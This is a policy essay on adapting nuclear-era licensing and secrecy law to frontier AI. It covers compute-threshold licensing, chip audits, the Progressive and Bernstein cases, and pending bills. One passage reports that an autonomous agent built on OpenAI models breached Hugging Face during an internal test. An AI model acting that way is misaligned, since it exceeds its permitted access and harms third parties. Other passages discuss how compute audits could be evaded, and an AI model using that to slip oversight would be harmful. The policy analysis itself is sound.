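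By the end of September, Khanna had turned this into a planned bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to the summary he gave CNBC (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*), the agency would license training as well as deployment and regulate advanced chips. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency, much as the NRC keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Employees who disabled safeguards or logging could face prosecution, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. The bill would ban self-improving models until federal safeguards existed and the agency approved the activity.

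Blake Scholl, who founded the supersonic aircraft company Boom, objected to Khanna's idea, arguing that the NRC had stopped new reactors. Utilities had begun to cancel reactor orders before the NRC opened, so it wasn't the only cause. But the worry about delay is, if anything, stronger for AI, where a commission could slow the industry to the pace of its reviews even if it approved every application. A utility that waits four years for a forty-year licence loses time equal to a tenth of the licence. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Opus 5 in July, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, or about one model every five weeks. If each had needed a three-month review, the company would have had two newer models waiting by the time the first one cleared.

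A commission could get around this by licensing a family of models and reviewing only what changed from one to the next. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this with new versions of an approved aircraft. But the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX as a variant of a much older aeroplane, and it crashed twice within five months. The important danger may be in a change that looked minor. Some supporters of licensing would also regard a slower industry as a benefit. Khanna's ban on self-improving models would stay in place unless the agency acted to lift it.

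Townhall's *Ro Khanna Says You Can’t Trust Tech Billionaires* (2026) argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would end up dictating the agency's rules because they have the lawyers, technical staff and lobbyists that smaller challengers lack. Altman's early enthusiasm for a nuclear-style regulator lends this some support. Khanna told CNBC that he had drawn on talks with AI safety nonprofits and not on what executives asked for, but that describes how he wrote the bill, and companies would have years to try to influence the agency afterwards. The article proposes instead that the leading companies check one another's work under a voluntary accord. That seems a weak answer to its own complaint, since the same companies would do the checking.

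Neither Khanna's supporters nor his critics have said much about who would sit on the commission. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Barack Obama, suggests five members and a chair, like the NRC, in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). He prefers a group to a single administrator because a group deliberates more. He would let the commission investigate companies, demand regular reports and impose civil penalties, but he leaves open whether it should issue licences.

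Sunstein would like the commission to be independent of the president, but he doubts that Congress can still arrange that. The AEC's commissioners were protected by limits on the president's power to dismiss them, and the Supreme Court has recently rejected such limits for most agencies, though not for the Federal Reserve. As a fallback, Sunstein suggests that the president publicly promise to leave the commissioners alone, but no court could enforce that promise. A president who can dismiss commissioners can also pressure them to favour one AI company over another when they grant licences, so this is a serious gap in any plan for an independent agency.

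### Data centres as big as power stations

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, posted publicly in July 2025), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes using chips to make licences enforceable. Companies could build up large concentrations of advanced chips only if they accepted oversight. Chips would serve the same purpose as government-owned fuel did in the first private reactors.

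His system would be introduced in stages. At first, a company would have to notify the government before a training run above a threshold of computing power, initially about 10^26 operations. Later it would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need approval before starting the run, as a company does before launching a rocket. It would need a second approval before releasing the model. Smaller runs would be exempt from the requirements before training, which partly answers the complaint that licensing favors incumbents, although a challenger would lose the exemption once it grew large enough to compete with them.

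Belfield thinks such a system could work because frontier training is hard to hide. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Another jump of that size, which he considers possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of the largest nuclear power plants. Few companies could pay for it. The AI chip supply chain is also narrower than the one for nuclear equipment. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, he reports, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

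An inspector who has found the building still doesn't know what the chips inside are doing, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Belfield proposes sending anonymised usage reports to an auditor. In one version, the auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn that the chip was busy without seeing the company's work. Belfield also wants inspectors to visit and check for tampering.

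He acknowledges that the argument would fail if developers could spread a training run over many small sites, or if better algorithms let them reach the same capabilities with far fewer chips. In either case, the regulator could no longer detect them. The second problem is harder, because a threshold set in computing power would then exempt models as capable as the licensed ones. It is also one reason Mark and Scher consider making AI research secret.

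Licensing is the first part of Belfield's plan. He also proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies build frontier models together, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States keeps control. He thinks outright nationalization is very unlikely, partly because the government has little recent experience running industries.

Belfield's proposal begins with the 1954 Act but may end close to the government monopoly of the 1946 Act, which the 1954 Act replaced. If a pilot project succeeded, the partnership could absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers might for a time sell their best chips only to it. Nobody else could then train a frontier model. The companies would keep their shares and could still profit, and the government would not have taken anyone's property.

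He compares the allied project with a purely private one and a purely American state one on seven counts. He ranks the allied project first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, second to the state project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, which he offers as a contribution to an open debate. He also notes that the F-35 is an imperfect precedent because the programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

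### What the licence would cover

Mark and Scher examine how approval regulation would hold up in an American court. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the nonprofits Khanna consulted. The three approval requirements Mark and Scher consider, for training a model, publishing its weights and providing API access, raise different problems.

The closest nuclear parallel is the NRC's two permissions, one to build a reactor and another to operate it. Mark and Scher also favor the NRC's insistence on features that prevent accidents. The AI equivalents would be air-gapping a system, which means keeping it off outside networks, and blocking attempts to copy the weights out of the building. They take from drug regulation the idea of talking to the developer at every stage, so that fewer surprises appear after approval.

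Before training a model, a developer would have to argue that it would be safe to release. The comparison with reactors is weakest here, because engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behavior from the drawings, while AI developers, as Belfield concedes, often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. At this stage a commission could examine the size of the training run, the security of the site and the plan for testing, but not the model itself. Tests during training, which Belfield also wants, are therefore more important than the initial permit.

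The other two gates, API access and publication of the weights, call for different degrees of caution. A company that provides a model through an API can switch it off if the commission revokes its licence. It can't withdraw published weights, because people will have copied them. A commission would therefore have good reason to approve a model for API access but refuse to let the company publish the weights.

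None of the three gates clearly covers what a company does with a finished model on its own premises. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) recounts that the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model. A permit to train might have imposed security conditions on that test, but a licence for release would have come too late. The auditors Khanna proposes placing inside laboratories would have had a better chance of noticing the breach.

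The statute would also have to specify how easily the commission could revoke a licence. The government generally needs to follow a fair procedure to take back an entitlement it has granted. The 1946 Act avoided much of this by letting the commission revoke a licence at any time. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a licensed training run will certainly claim some entitlement. Mark and Scher don't expect due process to cause serious trouble, but they advise Congress to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

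### Why a president could not set it up alone

The major questions doctrine is the main reason. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered an Environmental Protection Agency rule on coal-fired power plants. Congress had told the agency to identify the "best system of emission reduction", and the agency took this to include moving electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The Court held that a change so large needed clear authorization from Congress, which the phrase did not provide.

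Mark and Scher have no doubt that a court would treat AI licensing the same way. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and no existing agency has specific authority over what AI models can do. The federal institute that writes technical standards for AI cannot enforce them. The FAA might regulate AI in aircraft, and the FDA might regulate it in medical devices, but neither could stop a company from training a general-purpose model.

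A second decision, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), makes it even riskier to rely on an old law for this authority. The Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so judges now decide for themselves what the law means. Congress would have to state plainly that the commission may control training and release, though it would not have to list every measure the commission might take. The 1946 Act would have met this requirement easily, since Congress wrote the prohibitions into the Act itself.

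In the meantime, officials have used tools narrower than a general requirement to get permission in advance. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers in 2026 to restrict access to two Anthropic models.

A licensing law would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson hopes any guardrails will be voluntary. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in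 the Senate that month. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto.

### How long the rules would take

If Congress created the commission, the commission would still have to write rules on which models needed a licence and which tests they had to pass. It would need evidence for each choice, because courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary and capricious". Mark and Scher fear that the field would advance while the commission gathered that evidence.

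Once the agency has drafted a significant rule, the White House's regulatory review office can take up to 90 days to review it. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the agency must respond to the comments. The White House can take up to another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or respond to comments. A complex rule may stay open for comment for 180 days, which would bring the total to 360.

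The Paperwork Reduction Act requires a separate clearance whenever an agency asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. Mark and Scher list the steps: 60 days to approve a first notice, 4 to publish it, 60 for comments, 60 to approve a second notice, 4 to publish that, 20 to prepare and submit the file, and 60 for the White House budget office to review it. These add up to 268 days, but Mark and Scher say the process can last up to 208 because their total leaves out the final review.

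The rule and the paperwork would realistically take about nine months, because an agency can ask for comments on both in the same notice and much of the time overlaps. If the agency did one after the other, they would take 508 days, or nearly seventeen months. A company releasing models at Anthropic's pace in the summer of 2026 could put out seven or eight in nine months, and fourteen in seventeen.

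Mark and Scher call this delay unacceptable for a licensing regime, but it would apply only when the commission wrote or changed its rules. Decisions on individual applications under those rules need neither a public comment period nor a White House review. However, if developers found a way to get dangerous capabilities from half the computing power, the commission might need most of a year to lower its threshold, and until then models built that way could be released without a licence.

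A commission might be able to avoid some of the paperwork. Having only a handful of frontier developers would not keep it under the limit of ten if it issued a general rule, because the government's regulations count any reporting duty in such a rule as reaching at least ten. A better route is the exemption for facts that an agency's employees or agents observe directly. That exemption could plausibly cover auditors who worked inside the laboratories and reported to the agency, an advantage of Khanna's plan that he doesn't seem to have claimed.

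### Exemptions, and what they cost

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the commission from White House review, public comment and paperwork clearance. Congress can do so explicitly, or indirectly by setting a deadline that the normal process could not meet. According to Broadband Breakfast, Representative Ted Lieu's kill switch bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules, and one White House review alone can take that long.

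Removing the largest delay, White House review, may not require an act of Congress. The review rests on a 1993 executive order, which a president who wanted faster AI rules could amend. Only the comment period and the paperwork are required by statute. Independent commissions such as the NRC were outside the review until President Trump extended it to them in 2025. Without the review, the 240 days would shrink to 60 or fewer.

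An agency can also skip public comment when it has "good cause", for instance in an emergency. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 government survey, which found that agencies issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But courts read the exception narrowly. One court upheld its use for rules keeping security risks out of aircraft cockpits, more than a year after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Another blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport during the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because health officials had not justified skipping comment. A commission that relied on this exception for ordinary updates could not be sure that a court would uphold them.

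A statutory exemption from public comment would be safer for the commission but would remove a useful check. Public comment lets university researchers and small companies point out that a test measures the wrong thing, and it leaves a record that a court can compare with the agency's reasons. Without it, the commission would hear mostly from the large developers, whose engineers it would deal with every week. This would make the Townhall piece's prediction about incumbents more likely to come true.

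The commission's speed would help whoever controlled it, whatever their aims. Mark and Scher have in mind an agency that tightens its rules as models become more dangerous, but the same exemptions would let it relax a rule within days if the president wanted a particular model on the market. If Sunstein is right about the Supreme Court, the president could also dismiss any commissioner who objected.

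Sunstein would give up less, because his commission would make its ordinary rules in the usual way, subject to court review, and would have an express power to issue emergency rules and orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. The emergency power would cover a model found to be helping people build weapons, but it would not obviously cover a threshold that had gone out of date, which is the more common problem. Congress could address that by letting the commission change thresholds and tests immediately and take comments afterwards. Each change would lapse after a year unless the commission had responded to the comments.

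## Could AI research be made secret by law, as nuclear data was?

A licensing threshold set in computing power works only while dangerous models need that much to train. Suppose researchers at an American university publish a training method that gets the same results with a tenth of the computation. A model that used to take 10^26 operations, the threshold for Belfield's rules, now takes 10^25, and anyone who reads the paper can train one without telling the government. A commission could lower its threshold, but only slowly, and the lower threshold would cover many more developers. The alternative is to stop the method from spreading.

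AI research groups normally post their papers and code online as soon as they are ready. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share their work, describes this kind of openness as routine and expected in the field. Under a law that copied the 1946 Act's rules on restricted data, posting the same work could be a crime.

### How a born-secret rule would work

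Congress would first have to define what was secret. In 1946 it could tie the definition to atomic weapons and fissionable material. An AI law might cover "data concerning methods that substantially reduce the computation needed to train a frontier model". That would cover the university group's method, but also a better way of cleaning data or multiplying matrices. Any of these might also be used to train a program that reads X-rays. Congress could instead list particular techniques, but a list would miss techniques not yet invented and would show foreign laboratories which ones to pursue.

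Under a born-secret rule, the method would become secret as soon as a student got the result, before any official had heard of it. The students might not realise this, because a trick that saves computation on a small model often fails on a large one, and they wouldn't know for weeks whether they had found anything the statute covered. By the time they knew, they would probably have discussed it in a group chat, stored the code on a company's servers and told a co-author in Canada.

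Ordinary classification would not cover the university group's AI method, because the executive order that governs classification applies only to information the government owns, produces or controls. Export rules restrict some AI technology, but Mark and Scher note that these rules, unlike the atomic energy law, do not apply to academic researchers. The closest existing power over private ideas is in patent law. If the university applied for a patent on the method, the government could order it to keep the invention secret, but it could not do so if the group published without applying for a patent.

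Mark and Scher describe a system between ordinary classification and the 1946 Act. Certain agencies could classify kinds of research, including work done outside government, and anyone who published it would face consequences like those for leaking other classified information. If an agency had to classify a method before the restriction applied, researchers would at least get a warning. But the agency would have to find the method before they published it, a problem that an automatic rule is meant to avoid.

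The group would then need a way to get the method released. The Department of Energy, which now reviews restricted data for release, keeps a running list of its decisions. Mark and Scher say that it has released data to promote civilian nuclear power and to help verify arms-control treaties, and that physicists could easily have worked out much of what it released. An AI agency would have to decide much faster, because if a laboratory abroad published the same method six months later, the American group would have lost the credit and the public would have gained very little from the secrecy. Congress could require an answer within, say, 30 days and have the work released automatically if none came, though a busy agency might then refuse everything by default.

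If Congress also copied the 1946 Act's background checks, the professor might not be able to talk to her students about the project while they waited for clearance. Many doctoral students in AI are foreign citizens, who would find it hard to get one. The university would have to move the project into a secure building with cleared staff or drop it.

The penalties would depend on what the group knew. Under the 1946 Act, anyone who disclosed data with reason to believe it would help a foreign nation could be imprisoned for up to ten years. That condition would protect few people in AI, because a method that makes training ten times cheaper helps every country with a computer industry, and the professor could hardly claim not to know that. If she announced that she was going to post the paper, the government could ask a court for an injunction before she did.

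### Why the courts would probably object

An injunction like that is a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication. American courts have treated such bans as presumptively unconstitutional since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down an order closing a scandal sheet. The Court left room for a few exceptions, such as bans on publishing troop movements in wartime.

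The leading case on government secrets is *New York Times v. United States* (1971). The newspaper had obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the government asked the courts to stop it from printing them. The Supreme Court refused. Mark and Scher draw two lessons from the case. First, classifying a document doesn't by itself stop anyone from publishing it, because the government still has to go to court to enforce the secrecy. Second, the government can't rely on a general appeal to national security, but has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

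That wording comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, which only one other justice joined, so later courts have some freedom to depart from it. But if they applied it to the university group, the government would probably lose. The paper could cause harm only after somebody read it, collected the chips and data, trained a model, found that the model was dangerous, and then misused it or lost control of it. Each step takes time and might not happen, so it is hard to call the damage direct or immediate.

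Mark and Scher see this as the largest obstacle to classifying AI research. In September 2025, they wrote that AI had not yet shown that it could cause destruction, whereas the government could point to what atomic bombs had done. A court would want hard evidence, and no precedent clearly allows a prior restraint against a speculative risk, even an existential one. The evidence has become stronger since then, as a government lawyer could now cite Claude Mythos's skill at finding weaknesses in software. But that evidence is about a finished model, and the lawyer would still have to connect it to a paper on training.

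They advise Congress to avoid blanket bans on research and restrict only findings that meet the courts' test. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with born secrecy, which makes a whole category secret so that nobody has to assess each finding. A law that an agency could defend in court one paper at a time would be quite different from the 1946 Act.

The government would have a better chance if it prosecuted the professor after she had published. Two of the justices who voted for the newspapers in 1971 suggested that the government might still prosecute the papers after publication. A court would probably then ask whether the law served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. That test is demanding, but it doesn't require immediate harm. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to teach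 even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack. They use the case to defend licences for models, but it would also help with this kind of prosecution. The threat of prison might deter other groups, but a conviction would not make the professor's method secret again.

Mark and Scher call research classification a sound policy in their study but say they do not specifically endorse prioritizing it. These statements are compatible because they mainly examine whether such a law could survive in court, and say much less about whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, is also cautious about their legal conclusions. On its page for the study, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), it explains that Mark did most of the work in a mentoring project outside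 the team's expertise, and offers the analysis as a starting point.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Only one court has directly considered born secrecy. In the late 1970s Howard Morland, a freelance writer, tried to learn how a hydrogen bomb worked by interviewing scientists and Department of Energy employees. He used no classified documents. He wrote "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for The Progressive, a small left-wing magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. The magazine sent out a draft for comment, a copy reached the Department of Energy, and the government sued.

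The case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), went to the federal district court for western Wisconsin. On March 9 Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from disclosing any restricted data in the article. The government conceded that much of the science was public but argued, as Zhang and Henderson recount, that the article was dangerous because Morland had brought together concepts that nobody had previously disclosed "in conjunction with one another".

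*'Born Classified'* (James Goodale, 1979), a New York Law Journal column published while the case against The Progressive was pending, explained why the government's case was new. In the Pentagon Papers case, during which Goodale was the New York Times's general counsel, the government had at least been trying to recover secrets that someone had taken from it. Against The Progressive, it didn't have to show that anyone had leaked the information or that any official had classified it. It only had to show that the article fitted the definition of restricted data and that the magazine had the state of mind the statute required.

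Warren issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. The First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes him as saying that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights", but a mistaken ruling in its favor "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He reasoned that modern wars could begin without warning, and so likened the article to a report of troop movements, the exception the Supreme Court had allowed in *Near*.

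Judge Warren's reasoning would help a government that wanted to classify AI research. Morland's article was several steps away from any explosion. A country that used it would still have needed plutonium, a working fission bomb to set off the larger one, and years of engineering. Warren decided that the possible harm was severe enough to outweigh its remoteness. A judge who believed that a cheaper training method might lead to a catastrophe could reason the same way. But everyone in the courtroom agreed that hydrogen bombs existed and what they did, while people still disagree about the dangers of AI.

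The magazine appealed. While the appeal was pending, another Madison newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter from an amateur researcher that contained much the same information. BirminghamWatch, an Alabama news site, says that the Press Connection's staff worked overnight on a special edition so that the government would have no time to stop them. The Justice Department dropped the case as moot, and The Progressive published Morland's article that autumn, after a court order had blocked it for about six months. *At Last*, an editorial in Harvard's student newspaper, the Crimson, welcomed the outcome and called the government's security grounds "specious".

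The courts therefore never fully tested born secrecy. Warren granted a preliminary injunction without holding a trial. To do so, he had to find only that the government was reasonably likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favoured it. He also said that the expected harm would have justified an injunction even without the statute, so his decision doesn't establish that Congress may make private ideas secret by definition alone. No appeals court ruled on the question, and his decision doesn't bind other judges. The law remains in force mainly because nobody has had both the occasion and the standing to challenge it again.

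Readers also learned from the lawsuit that Morland had got something right, and six months of litigation gave other people time to work it out. If the government sued the university group, thousands of AI researchers would likewise learn that a much cheaper training method existed and roughly who had found it. Many of them could test their own ideas the same evening, which nobody could do with a theory of the hydrogen bomb.

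### Is a training method speech?

After the case collapsed, a House committee examined the broader problem in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1980), which covered restricted data, secret patents and cryptography (the study of codes). Cryptography is probably the closer precedent for AI, because its products are ideas and software that anyone with a computer can use.

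As a graduate student in mathematics, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper on Snuffle along with its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. It counted publishing the program where foreigners could read it as export. Bernstein sued, arguing that the rules kept him from teaching the algorithm, presenting it at conferences or discussing it online. In *Bernstein v. Department of State* (1996), a federal district court in California agreed that his code was speech.

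In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that result. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. Mark and Scher stress a limit on the ruling, which they read as declining to treat object code as speech. Object code is the version of a program that a machine runs, and people can hardly read it. Bernstein's claim concerned source code, so the judges' view of object code did not decide his case.

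Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. Engineers write training algorithms in Python, a programming language, and others can read, discuss and improve them. Graduate courses teach many of the same techniques. Weights are trillions of numbers that control what a machine does, and nobody discusses them one by one. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architect may express something in the façade but not in the lift shafts. They concede that critics will find expression and function harder to separate in a language model, since its function is to produce text.

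The Constitution would therefore give the university group the strongest protection for what the government most wanted to keep secret. If the students released a trained model, a commission could probably require a licence for the weights. Their paper and code would be much harder to suppress, even though they would let every competent laboratory train its own model. Mark and Scher also cite cases in which courts upheld restrictions on software, including code for making untraceable guns and for simulating nuclear reactors. Most of those restrictions were aimed at what the software did, whereas a law against explaining a training method would be aimed at the explanation.

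The *Bernstein* ruling does not bind any court because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules before they did. Mark and Scher give a less direct reason, that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it. Other courts can still find the *Bernstein* reasoning persuasive. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, also held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it told judges to consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest. A university in Ohio would therefore have a firmer precedent than one in California.

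Mark and Scher think that courts may give commercial research less protection than academic work. A company that has found a cheaper training method usually wants to keep it from competitors, so it has little reason to sue for the right to publish. A secrecy law would mainly affect departing engineers, who would risk prison as well as a lawsuit for taking the method to another laboratory. That could slow the spread of AI techniques more than any restriction on universities. But the law would also give the company a legal monopoly on its discovery for as long as the secrecy lasted, unless Congress copied the parts of the 1946 Act that forced licensees to share technical data.

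### Enforcing secrecy without plutonium

Controls on materials have always reinforced nuclear secrecy. Someone who learned how a bomb worked still needed uranium or plutonium, which governments could guard. Mark and Scher point out that AI has no equally rare ingredient. A researcher can share a method from a personal computer and start experimenting on the same machine, so controls on materials would do little to help an agency enforce secrecy.

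This is less true of frontier models, which still need enormous numbers of advanced chips, so a student who downloaded the university group's paper could not train one. But the method would cut the number of chips needed to a tenth, and the next discovery might cut it again. Physical controls therefore weaken every time secrecy fails, whereas Morland's article did not make plutonium easier to get.

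The agency would also have to find out about discoveries before researchers published them. The government had a few weeks' warning about Morland's article because a magazine takes time to edit and print. An AI researcher can post a paper on a public server in an afternoon, without an editor. To get similar warning, the agency would need to have universities submit papers in advance or monitor researchers' communications. In the early 1980s, cryptographers voluntarily agreed to let the National Security Agency look at their papers before publication. That arrangement depended on a small field whose members mostly knew one another, and AI is a far larger field.

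Criminal trials have a further problem, because the government may have to discuss a secret in public to convict someone of revealing it. Mark and Scher report that officials therefore often deal with leaks through internal discipline, and that prosecutions over restricted data are especially rare. Ben-Ami Kadish was arrested in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to an Israeli agent. The documents included nuclear weapons data, but prosecutors charged him with espionage and not under the atomic energy law. To convict the professor, prosecutors might have to prove that her method worked, which a foreign laboratory would want to know before spending money on it.

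The government can lose a secret quickly even when it controls who sees it. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted top-secret assessments of the war in Ukraine on Discord, a chat service, and they were circulating widely by early 2023. He had a clearance and had signed agreements to protect what he saw. A born-secret rule for AI would have to work on people with no clearance and no such agreement, including some who didn't know they had discovered a secret.

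The law would also not bind researchers abroad. The co-author in Toronto could finish the paper alone, and any other group abroad with the same idea could write its own. The United States could ask its allies to pass similar laws, but China would have no reason to hide a discovery unless it wanted the advantage for itself.

### Nuclear secrets inside AI models

Nuclear secrecy law may already apply to AI in a narrower way. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's bomb-building instructions can be restricted data. They rely largely on the *Progressive* case, because Morland had also assembled his account from public sources. They also mention John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public information. He wanted to show that the government needed to guard plutonium better, and it responded by classifying his work. Zhang and Henderson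 think models become more likely to reproduce what Phillips did as they become as capable as physics students.

Zhang and Henderson doubt that it would help a company much to argue that it never meant to reveal anything. In their reading, once Warren found that the magazine's article could injure the United States, he largely assumed that the magazine had reason to believe it would. AI companies' own warnings about the danger make it easier to prove that they had such reason. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that its models were "substantially closer" to posing real nuclear, chemical and biological risks.

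The consequences differ for open and closed models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter the answers, in which case only a bad answer might count as restricted data. It can't reliably filter a model whose weights it has published, so Zhang and Henderson think the law may already forbid releasing some capable models.

Restricted data rules put people who test AI models for nuclear risks in an awkward position. If a model gives a tester working bomb instructions, the tester may be holding restricted data, and may communicate it by sending the answer to a colleague. The statute's penalties depend on intent to do harm or reason to believe that the data will do harm, which should protect an honest tester who tells only the government. But a tester without a clearance has no reliable way to know whether the instructions are correct, and publishing the details would be dangerous.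 Large companies can talk to officials privately. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a formal testing process so that smaller developers can get guidance too. They also want it to test AI systems that carry out scientific research on their own, which might reconstruct nuclear secrets that were not in their training data.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have made developers liable when their models helped someone cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue that even if the bill had become law, a court might have blocked the nuclear part, because the Atomic Energy Act regulates the same information and has no clause preserving state laws on the subject. States may not add rules in a field that federal law fully occupies. The argument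 would not apply to state rules on biological or chemical weapons, which the Act does not cover.

Courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech, and this could make the nuclear law easier to enforce against an AI company than it was against The Progressive, since Morland's article was plainly speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes one of the first judges to consider the question, who doubted that "words strung together by an LLM" were speech. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that AI outputs are not protected, while other scholars consider them the speech of the programmers, the users or even the AI itself. If the judge and Salib are right, the government could restrict a model's nuclear answers without meeting the test for a prior restraint. That would not help it suppress the university group's paper, which has human authors.

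Zhang and Henderson end by doubting the whole approach. They suggest that if an ordinary person with a chatbot can reconstruct nuclear secrets, the government might do better to control what people can do with the knowledge. For bombs, this means guarding plutonium, as Phillips wanted. For the training method, it would mean controlling chips or licensing large training runs, but the method would weaken both controls.

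### Has anyone in government proposed it?

The best-known claim that officials have considered secrecy for AI research comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss about meetings with members of the Biden administration. By his account, they said that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI if it had to. He said they also discouraged him from funding AI start-ups, telling him that a few large companies would end up working closely with the government.

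This is one participant's account of private conversations. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups and he had supported Donald Trump's campaign, so he had reasons to portray the administration unfavorably. He may also have mistaken a remark about the government's powers for a plan to use them. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on their largest training runs, but it did not make their research secret. Biden would have needed Congress to do that, as Mark and Scher explain. The comparison with physics was legally accurate, but the physicists who worked on bombs mostly did so in government laboratories, while the mathematics behind AI is in textbooks all over the world.

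The government's interventions in 2026 have been about access to models. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that the White House ordered Anthropic not to give more people access to Mythos, and that it was considering making developers get permission before releasing any highly capable model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* adds that the White House had no specific legal authority for this and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. The order left Anthropic's researchers free to publish how they had trained the model, although Mowshowitz calls it prior restraint.

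Some people who fear superintelligent AI would go much further and forbid researchers to discuss certain ideas with one another. Others who share this fear reply that a ban would make it harder for outsiders to judge how dangerous AI is, or to check a company's claim that its model is safe. For example, if the university group's method made models ten times cheaper to train but also harder to control, other researchers would be best placed to discover the problem, and they would not be allowed to read the paper.

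## How much of the atomic model is in the bills before Congress?

None of the main AI bills before Congress in December 2026 would give the government ownership of a frontier model or make a training method secret by law. Several would require developers to show their models to federal officials, and a few would require permission before release. Two texts mention nationalization, but both would only have the Energy Department study it. Senator Sanders's fund would come closer to state ownership, but it would hold stock in the companies, which would keep their models.

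### Testing at the Energy Department

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced on September 29, 2025, by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The choice of department is the bill's most direct link to the 1946 act, since the Department of Energy inherited the AEC's laboratories and weapons work. An earlier Senate proposal, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, listed a new agency and the Department of Energy among the possible homes for AI oversight, the latter because of its supercomputers and long experience with restricted data.

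The programme would cover any system that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold Belfield suggests for his first stage. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which needs the president's signature like any other law. That could take even longer than ordinary rulemaking, and until Congress acted, models trained with methods that need fewer operations could fall outside the programme. The senators may have required Congress's approval to stop a Secretary from extending the programme to small companies on his own.

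The duties would apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system, so a start-up that reworked a very large open-weight model could have the same duties as the company that trained it. Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, give the Secretary whatever the tests require, which may include code, training data, weights and training details. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying. Deploying means giving access to anyone outside the company, whether by selling the model, offering an API or publishing the weights.

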